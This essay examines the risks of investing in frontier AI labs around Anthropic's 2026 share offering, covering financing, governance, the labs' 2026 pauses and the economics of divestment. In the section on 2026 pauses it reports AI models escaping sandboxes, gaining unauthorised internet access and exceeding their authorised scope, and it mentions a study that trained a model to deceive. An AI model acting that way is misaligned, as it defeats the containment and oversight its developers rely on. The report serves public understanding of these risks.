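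Anthropic's easiest large deal to leave is with SpaceX's AI unit, which will supply Nvidia chips for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Leaving would save Anthropic up to $37 billion a year, about a third of its average compute bill from late 2027. But SpaceX also develops its own models, so it could use the chips to compete with Anthropic.

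Some of the debt becomes more expensive if revenue disappoints. Anthropic can pay part of what it owes the chip company Broadcom with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, UA.News reports. On the full amount, that would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, at the expense of existing shareholders. The extra interest is small compared with the compute bill, but a slowdown could trigger it.

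Suppliers and lenders have a stake in Anthropic's growth too. In October, four financial firms agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion.

Selling shares leaves a company more freedom than borrowing does, because it never has to repay shareholders and owes them no interest. Anthropic similarly told investors that money from the IPO could give it more choice of equipment and funding. An investor who buys new shares therefore funds faster development but also makes a pause easier to survive. Shareholders can still sell their shares, which lowers the price at which the company can sell new ones.

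### The pressure to release new models

Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). If releases overlap, the company can delay one model while it sells and improves others. But it can't stop all releases for long without risking the revenue it counted on when it signed its contracts.

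Shareholders also expect growth. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic was worth around $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, including shares it may still issue. That is about 26 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace, a price that makes sense only if investors expect much larger profits later. The successful sale also increased the pressure on OpenAI to list its own shares. OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June but delayed its plans, and the Los Angeles Times connects the delay with mounting safety risks. If that is right, OpenAI gave up a chance to raise money partly for safety, although it could still list in 2027.

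Anthropic's 5,300 employees also hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. They have promised to give 80% of it to charity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

### Who could order a slowdown

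Public shareholders can't vote to speed Anthropic up. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly but can replace the directors it appointed. The founders effectively control the other three seats. Through Founder LLC, they hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

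Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could legally defend a costly delay as part of their duty to people outside the company. Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities because of this duty. But directors must also weigh shareholders' interests, so the company's status doesn't require them to delay.

OpenAI, which became a public benefit corporation in 2025, has stricter rules on paper. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that the company's directors must consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, and that a safety committee can halt a model's release.

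A weakness of Anthropic's trust is that the founders and shareholders can dissolve it. NPR reports that this would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder could therefore block it, but if all seven agreed, the trustees would need shareholders' help to stop them. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. He also expects that when a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will fall and investors will press the company to change course.

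The founders also have influence over who joins the board. Because the trust controls a majority of seats, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

Directors' legal power may also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits when they dismissed Altman in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he was back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. The directors had said they had lost confidence in him, not that they wanted to slow development. Still, they had the authority to dismiss him but could not make the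 decision last, because the company depended on the people who opposed his dismissal.

Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at Berkeley, thinks agreement between Anthropic's founders and its trust helped the company hold back its Mythos model for several months. But he told NPR that they believed they were ahead at the time. Nobody has yet seen what they would do if Anthropic were behind and short of money.

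In a speech at the stock exchange on the first day of trading, Amodei responded to these doubts by saying that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He also argued that the money from the offering strengthened the company's resolve. His argument has some support, because a lab with $250 billion can wait longer than one that has to raise money every few months. But the labs' behaviour in 2026 is better evidence than his speech of whether the company will wait.

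### What the labs stopped in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to track AI risks, had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment, and under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that the company made the change to avoid slowing development (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

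Fudan University summarises a report that argues for such a condition. The report proposes a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped, because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. This is a reasonable argument about a long halt, but the condition makes the promise almost empty, since a lab rarely has a large lead and its rivals have never all agreed to stop.

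Even without the promise, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped several things later in the year.

| Start | Lab | What stopped | For how long | Whether rivals followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training, including its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Two weeks for most of it; the large run resumed on August 28 | Anthropic paused some training over its own incidents |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | OpenAI had its own pause |
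| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | About four weeks | No; Google released new models |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 | No |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed limits but no matching delay |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Both labs were responding to their own failures, so the timing is weak evidence that one lab acted because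 the other did.

In the broader September pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. On October 23 it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models. By then it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

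OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models looked for ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. So OpenAI made a specific repair during the four-week pause, which is what a pause is supposed to allow. The repair fixed containment but not the model's tendency to test its limits.

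OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but did not stop its research. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Seven weeks after the news, it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, and in December it agreed to make its Astra models available to more developers, as *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports.

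Holding back a release costs a lab revenue and protects the public from misuse. But if the lab keeps using the model for research, the model can still help build a stronger one. Employees of both companies told Axios, according to Exame, that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public. They were debating whether to keep future models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic said that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk.

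### Amodei's call and the White House accord

On September 12, Amodei published his first call to pace development. He asked labs to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies to agree on common checks, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*.

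No lab stopped work in response that month, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. The two labs have done more to keep their promise on evaluators, but not everything they announced. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have let evaluators in without giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

On September 29, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. It would help slow development mainly if the auditors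 learned enough about each lab to make a later agreement on speed credible.

### The six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No incident had forced the delay, and he said he would extend it if necessary.

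Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company had also paused new general releases of frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

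*Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody outside can confirm the delay. It also objects that the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough, and that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. The article accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

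He also points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so the delay did not affect the products it was selling that quarter. The shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which explains an unknown part of the rise, but investors did not punish the company. The delay was therefore a mild test of the safeguards, because the founders and trustees did not have to choose between safety and a falling share price.

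The second measure was a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, and wants a regulator to be able to extend the wait. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

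The length of the wait before a new model can be used in capability research matters a great deal. Anthropic's releases of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were 48 days apart. If new frontier models finished training at that interval, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research 29% of the time. A 60-day wait would last until after the next model had finished training, so researchers would always work with an older one. Either rule would slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it, because the older models would still help.

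So far the pauses do not appear to have slowed the overall pace much. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI tools, NPR reports. The assessment came too early to show any effect of the pretraining delay, but it suggests that delaying one stage of development by a few weeks can have little effect compared with the acceleration in the rest. Anthropic was also considering requiring humans to review decisions in some research processes, The Standard reports. That rule could limit the acceleration more directly.

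These cases show that a lab with enormous commitments can stop parts of its work for weeks, even when no incident forces it to. No lab stopped all capability research or accepted a delay long enough to put its contracts at risk.

### The objection about China and less careful firms

Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". His main worry is that authoritarian states could get powerful AI first. Domestically, a careful lab that slows down may also let a less careful one take the lead. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, while OpenAI was repairing its training environment and Anthropic was preparing its delay.

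The objection is stronger against a long halt than a short delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that size if Chinese developers kept their pace. A lab could absorb that loss once, but if every American lab paused this long with each new model, the lead would be gone after four to eight models unless something also slowed China.

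Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to do this. He supports three bills meant to restrain China's progress, including one on chip security. If they work, they would lengthen the lead and give American labs more time for safety. thezvi agrees, and also doubts that Chinese labs would push the frontier far ahead by themselves after catching up. To the extent that they follow American research, slower progress in the United States would slow them too, and the lead would shrink by less than the delay.

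A safety-minded lab also does not need to be first to influence the others. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says rivals then take more interest in those practices. thezvi replies that a lab in second place can do the same. He thinks that by racing at the front, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions, which he considers inadequate.

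Careless domestic rivals are easier to deal with than foreign ones because one law can bind every company in the country. Amodei proposes a federal law with risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a ban on training or deploying models above certain capability levels without suitable safeguards. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered within hours with a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass humans until safety methods improve. They also want common rules so that a cautious company doesn't lose to a reckless one. They did not explain what government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

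Critics suspect that such laws would protect the largest labs from competition. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to write the industry's rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only firms with large legal teams could comply, and that Amodei does not explain who would control the regulators. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is public. Anthropic may well gain from the rules it proposes, but a limit on speed would also restrict Anthropic, and a regulator could exempt all but the few companies that train frontier models.

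An American law would not bind Chinese labs, so a much longer slowdown would probably need an agreement that each side could verify. Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments, but he warns that compliance would be hard to check. He has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause if China joined it. thezvi suspects he would not, because Amodei also argues that AI's benefits are too great to give up and that Anthropic can build it safely. If so, competition with China is only part of why he refuses to stop.

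## How much difference one investor makes

Investors can answer the case against funding frontier labs by arguing that the labs would have raised the money anyway. If that is true, their investment adds almost no funding and therefore almost no danger. The strength of this argument depends on what the investor buys and how many others refuse to invest.

### New shares and traded shares

A dollar spent on a lab's new shares can add as much as a dollar to its budget. Buying existing shares helps the lab only through the share price. A higher price lets it raise more from its next share sale, pay staff with fewer shares, or borrow on slightly better terms.

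This indirect gain can't exceed the size of the purchase, as a participant in *Ethical AI investments?*, an online forum discussion, pointed out. If every $1,000 spent on Microsoft shares made Microsoft more than $1,000 richer, the company could profit by buying its own shares, and it would keep buying until the effect shrank.

The same participant made a rough estimate of the actual effect, when Microsoft's shares cost about $300:

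1. Selling $300,000 of shares lowers the price by one cent for one month.
2. Lenders would charge Microsoft two percentage points more if its share price fell by $200, so a one-cent fall raises its interest rate by 0.0001 percentage points.
3. On $60 billion of debt, that costs $60,000 a year, or $5,000 for the month.
4. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending goes to AI, its AI budget falls by $500.

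On these guesses, additionality is about 1.7% for Microsoft as a whole and 0.17% for its AI work. The one-cent fall is probably too large, as the participant admitted. The one-tenth share looks too small today, because Microsoft would probably put most of an extra dollar into AI.

Some investors also think the largest technology companies have so much cash that their share prices don't affect their AI spending, though this is less convincing now that these companies borrow heavily to build data centres. Even if a purchase does raise the share price, the effect may not last. If professional investors think the price has been pushed too high, they sell until it falls back. They then make a small profit at the buyer's expense, and the company gains almost nothing.

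### What divestment does to the cost of capital

Economists have studied the same question for investors who sell shares in polluting or otherwise harmful companies. When enough of them sell, the price has to fall before others will buy. This raises the company's cost of capital (the return it must offer investors), so some projects are no longer worth funding.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much ethical investors raise the cost of capital for the US companies whose stocks they avoid. The result depends on the fraction of capital that belongs to ethical investors, the fraction of firms they avoid, and how closely those firms' returns follow the rest of the market. They put ethical investors at less than 2% of stock market wealth and the avoided firms at about a quarter of all firms, which gives a rise of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage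 points. A company that needed a 10% return to justify a new project would then need 10.0044%.

Standard portfolio theory shows why the effect is so small. If a fraction *q* of investors refuse to hold certain stocks, everyone else must hold more of them than they would like, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. Only the part of the risk that differs from the rest of the market matters, because they would bear the common part anyway. For stocks about as volatile as the market, this gives

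*rise in cost of capital = P × d × (1 − ρ²) × q/(1 − q)*

*P* is the extra return that investors want for holding stocks instead of safe assets, *d* is the avoided firms' share of the market, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other firms. With *P* at 6%, *d* at 25%, *q* at 2% and ρ at 0.925, a correlation chosen here to match Berk and van Binsbergen's result, the formula gives 0.44 basis points. With such a high correlation, the avoided stocks and the others are close substitutes. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that some investors will hold more of the "dirty" stocks "for almost no inducement".

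The 2% figure is open to dispute. According to slides for Gormsen, Huber and Oh's *Climate Capitalists*, funds that apply environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria hold 25% of financial assets under management. Even with *q* at 25%, the formula gives only about 7 basis points. Berk got 8 basis points in an earlier version of the work, using a trade group's much higher estimate of ethical investing, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. He found that a rise of one percentage point would require 86% of investors to refuse. In the later version, the fraction needed for a significant effect is over 80%.

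Berk and van Binsbergen also checked the prediction against market data. They studied companies that joined or left the FTSE USA 4 Good Index because their ESG status had changed. The largest social index fund tracks this index, yet the companies' share prices and cost of capital hardly moved.

A single AI company is a much smaller part of the market than a quarter of all stocks, but it is harder to replace with something similar. Suppose that it makes up 2% of the market, has a correlation of 0.6 with other stocks and is twice as volatile as the market. The doubled volatility multiplies the formula's result by four. Suppose also that its share price falls by 30% for each percentage point added to its cost of capital, because most of the profits investors are paying for are far in the future. These numbers are illustrative.

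| Investors who refuse | Rise in cost of capital | Fall in share price | Implied additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.034 points | 1% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.31 points | 9% | 0.18 |

If a tenth of investors refuse to buy and the price falls by 1%, the company raises about 1% less from a given number of new shares. The company therefore loses roughly a tenth of the refused money, an additionality of 0.10. This figure rises as more investors refuse, because the remaining buyers have to hold more of the stock.

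### Where withdrawing money has worked

Coal companies had more trouble replacing lost funding. *Can Finance Save the World?* (Green and Vallee, 2023) studied bank policies against lending to the coal industry. Coal firms had borrowed from different banks, and the banks' policies differed in timing and strictness, so the researchers could compare firms whose usual lenders withdrew with firms whose lenders stayed.

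Coal firms facing strong bank exit policies cut their borrowing by a quarter compared with unaffected firms, according to CleanTechnica's *Divestment From Coal Does Work!*, which describes a 2022 version of the study. Few found other lenders to make up the difference, and their power plants were more likely to close. The published version, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, estimates that the policies reduced emissions from energy production by the equivalent of 0.62 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

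This is consistent with Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate, which concerns people trading existing shares, whereas a bank that refuses a loan withholds new money. The banks with exit policies had supplied 60% of the coal industry's debt financing, according to ECGI's *The Invisible Hand Bids Adieu to Coal*, which put a much larger share of the industry's usual funding at stake than the 2% in the stock market estimate.

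Frontier labs have some large funders, such as the four firms financing the equipment that Anthropic leases. A lender that refused such a deal would be harder to replace than a person who declined to buy shares. But many lenders considered coal a poor investment even before climate policies, whereas AI companies promise enormous profits. Berk and van Binsbergen think that when a project is profitable, plenty of other investors will step in.

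Companies may also react to investors more than market prices suggest. Gormsen and colleagues collected firms' estimates of their own cost of capital and found that green firms have put theirs one percentage point lower since 2016. That is more than 200 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Some energy companies also applied a lower rate to their green divisions, so the belief affected how they judged projects. But governments as well as investors became more concerned about the climate at that time, so the difference can't all be attributed to investors. In a survey of academics included in the researchers' slides, 21% thought green firms had a lower cost of capital, 23% thought they did not, and 55% were unsure.

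### A worked example

The acceleration argument's formula can now be applied to one person:

*added risk = money × additionality × months gained per dollar × risk added per month*

Take someone who buys $10,000 of new shares in a frontier lab. Every input here is illustrative:

- Additionality is 0.10, as in the example with a tenth of investors refusing.
- Each additional $100 billion brings dangerous AI forward by one month, which is within the range of two-thirds of a month to 1.3 months estimated earlier.
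- Each month adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people.

The lab gets $1,000 that it would not otherwise have had. This brings dangerous AI forward by a hundred-millionth of a month, or about a fortieth of a second, and raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100 billion. With eight billion people at risk, that is 0.08 expected deaths. An investor with $125,000 would add one expected death.

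The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Expected deaths per $10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| Additionality of 0.017, as in the Microsoft estimate | 0.014 |
| Additionality of 1 | 0.8 |
| Two-thirds of a month per $100 billion | 0.05 |
| 1.3 months per $100 billion | 0.10 |
| 0.01 percentage points of risk per month | 0.008 |
| 1.3 percentage points of risk per month | 1.0 |
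| Each month gained lowers risk by 0.1 points | −0.08 |

The answer depends mostly on additionality and the risk per month. The 1.3 points come from Gan's scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the 0.01 is an invented figure for someone who thinks the danger is small. Switching from one figure to the other changes the result more than a hundredfold. The number of months per dollar matters much less within the estimated range, though that number could be much larger if one sale of shares led other investors to fund further growth.

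### When a contribution is too small to notice

Nobody would notice a fortieth of a second. Philosophers disagree about whether people have a reason to avoid such tiny contributions to a collective harm, and much of the debate is about shoppers who buy factory-farmed meat.

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that an act can matter because of a small chance of a large effect. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most customers make no difference to the order, but one in every 25 triggers a new crate. A customer who doesn't know whether their purchase will be the trigger has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to be ordered. The expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered each chicken separately.

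A share offering can work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the banks running Anthropic's sale add $1 to the price for every extra $10 billion of orders. A $10,000 order then has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an increase. If it does, Anthropic gets $1 more for each of its 956 million new shares. The expected gain is $956, so additionality is almost 0.10, even though the order will almost certainly not affect the price.

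Mark Budolfson objects that the expected effect of one purchase can be far smaller than the average effect of all purchases. Slack in supply chains, such as stock that shops throw away, can absorb small changes in demand before they reach the producer. A shopper who knows this has good reason to think that one purchase is much less likely to affect production than Kagan assumes.

The first-day rise in Anthropic's share price suggests that the banks could have sold every share at $83 without any particular small buyer, so each order was probably less likely to change the price than in the example. Budolfson's objection therefore lowers the estimate of additionality, but it doesn't show that additionality is zero. Participants in *Ethical AI investments?* disagreed about this. One thought a small investor could round the effect to zero, and another replied that a low probability of impact doesn't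 make the expected impact negligible.

Julia Nefsky argues in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that people can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. In her view, an act can help if it is part of what causes the outcome and the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. Once that is no longer possible, a further contribution is superfluous.

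On this view, an investor in a new lab's first funding round helps it to get started if the round might otherwise fall short. A small buyer in November has a better excuse, because the offering already had more than enough demand. Likewise, turning down the shares helps to slow AI only if enough other people might refuse too, and an organised campaign can make that more likely. An investor can't learn from Nefsky's account how strong the reason to refuse is, or whether a large financial gain would outweigh it.

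### Funding the more careful lab

Some investors agree that AI is dangerous and fund a lab for that reason. The best-known case is Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part, according to amuse in *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to AI safety campaigners. Tallinn also pays for work on the dangers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable fund associated with him, recommended more than $2 million in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced some of the inputs to Gan's model.

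One argument for such a lab is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an Anthropic project from 2023 in which Hubinger planned to train a version of Claude to deceive its users. His team wanted to test whether standard safety training would remove the deception. The experiment required a capable model, though not necessarily the most capable one.

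A second argument is that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so a careful developer should be the one to do it. Anthropic wrote in June that if a slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, thinks this belief keeps the company racing. He wrote that its staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed that developers see themselves as racing less responsible rivals, and said they also continue because of commercial incentives.

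The reasoning holds only if the careful lab is safer by enough to make up for the speed the investment adds. Suppose that $100 billion for this lab brings superintelligence forward by one month and adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, as in the worked example, and that its AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 30% for a rival's. To break even, the investment must raise the careful lab's chance of finishing first by one percentage point, because 1% of the 10-point gap is 0.1 points. If a month adds 1.3 points of risk instead, the required increase is 13 points.

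People close to the debate disagree about how much safer Anthropic is. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, listed actions by the company that he thinks conflict with its mission, including signing deals for $500 billion of compute, spending heavily on faster AI research and weakening its promise to pause. Amodei answered with his own list of costly decisions, such as delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological information aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these decisions cost the company a lot, but thinks it had to make several of them for other reasons. He considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

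A new lab also adds a competitor, which makes the race more dangerous in several of the models discussed earlier, and it can make racing look respectable. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, said that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Rob Miles, debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

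The early backers probably had more influence than their investment suggests. If each $100 billion brings dangerous AI forward by a month, their $124 million would have brought it forward by less than an hour. But that money helped start Anthropic, which has since raised nearly $250 billion and now competes with OpenAI for the lead. The early backers therefore deserve an unusually large share of the credit if Anthropic has made AI safer, or of the blame if it has mainly intensified the race. An investor who buys Anthropic shares in 2026 can't have the same effect, because the company already exists and can raise money from many other people.

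### Campaigns aimed at buyers

SOC Investment Group, an American organisation that presses companies on labour rights and corporate governance, first urged Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the November offering. On November 10 it published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious, but the sale went ahead. Persuading one bank could in principle delay an entire offering, but persuading one buyer changes very little.

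On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety released the MisAnthropic Statement, whose central claim is that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In it, the centre accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff as it weakened its commitments. The centre also accused the company of resisting AI laws in California and New York. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the record is more mixed. Anthropic proposed changes to one Californian bill and said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and later supported a transparency law.

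More than 80 people signed the statement, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist. The computer scientist Judea Pearl also signed, as did Soares, who wants a worldwide halt. Other signatories were Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. Support from people who disagree about how fast AI should be developed makes the charge of hypocrisy more credible. Their support is weaker evidence about the danger, because they don't share a view of it and the statement is not a technical test of Anthropic's models.

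The statement contains no specific request to investors. However, Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed it and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, urged people considering Anthropic's shares to think twice before risking the lives of their loved ones, according to UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO*. He also objected that Anthropic warns of extinction while presenting faster AI development to investors as a competitive advantage.

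Anthropic did not immediately comment on the statement. It had already defended changing its pause policy, arguing that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. In September, after Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the statement too strong. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a partisan newsletter article, accused the signatories of wanting power over AI themselves and of being willing to let China take the lead.

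The campaign had no visible effect on the sale. Anthropic sold its shares above the expected range of $70 to $78. But the statement came out on the day Anthropic announced the sale price, which left investors almost no time to cancel their orders. The campaign was therefore a poor test of what one could do if it began months earlier and concentrated on the largest buyers and lenders.

### Refusing, voting or donating the gains

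An investor who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous can refuse to fund it. Refusing has the most effect when the company needs new money and has few other sources, as in an early funding round or a large loan. Selling shares on the stock exchange has much less effect. One participant in *Ethical AI investments?* sold shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta to avoid investing "in the end of humanity", without expecting to change anything. Not wanting to take part is a coherent reason to sell, but selling leaves the danger almost the same.

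How an investor uses the money instead may matter more than the decision not to invest in AI. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that investors create the most social value when they fund worthwhile projects that would lose money, because nobody else will fund them. By the same reasoning, a dollar given to safety research with no commercial use makes much more difference than a dollar withheld from a popular stock.

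Berk recommends keeping the shares and voting. When an ethical investor sells, the buyer probably cares less about the harm, so the company loses a critic. A minority of shareholders can sometimes replace a company's managers, which takes far fewer people than the 86% needed for effective divestment. This advice works badly at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the general vote and a trust appoints most of the board. Large shareholders could do more at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder has voting control, but they would have to persuade other owners to accept lower profits for the sake of people outside the company.

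A third option is to invest and donate the profits. Whether the donation outweighs the added risk depends on the same uncertain inputs. In the worked example, $10,000 of new shares added 0.08 expected deaths. Suppose the shares return 10 percentage points more than the investor's next-best choice, and the investor gives this extra $1,000 to a charity that saves one life for every $5,000. The gift saves 0.2 lives, more than the 0.08 deaths expected from the investment. If the shares return only three points more, the gift saves 0.06 lives, which is less than the investment adds in expected deaths. If each month of acceleration adds 1.3 points of risk, the investment adds about one expected death, far more than either donation would offset.

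Only the extra return counts, because the investor could also have donated the profits from a safer investment. The comparison treats lives as interchangeable. The people the charity saves are mostly not the people the investor puts at risk, and someone who thinks it is wrong to endanger others without their consent may not accept that one group's gain makes up for the other's loss.

Donors who hold AI shares also have a conflict of interest. A pause in development could lower the value of those shares and leave them with less to give, so they have a reason to oppose it even if it would make the world safer. The groups they support may feel the same pressure. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that some organisations agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement in private but would not sign it because they feared losing relationships or funding.

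## Whether all technology investment carries the same kind of risk

An investor can accept that funding a frontier lab adds some danger and still think AI carries the same kind of risk as any other new technology. People who funded railways, cars and power stations also endangered bystanders, and few people today wish they had not invested. On this view, a rule against risky investment would have stopped much of what made the modern world richer and healthier.

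### The case against precaution

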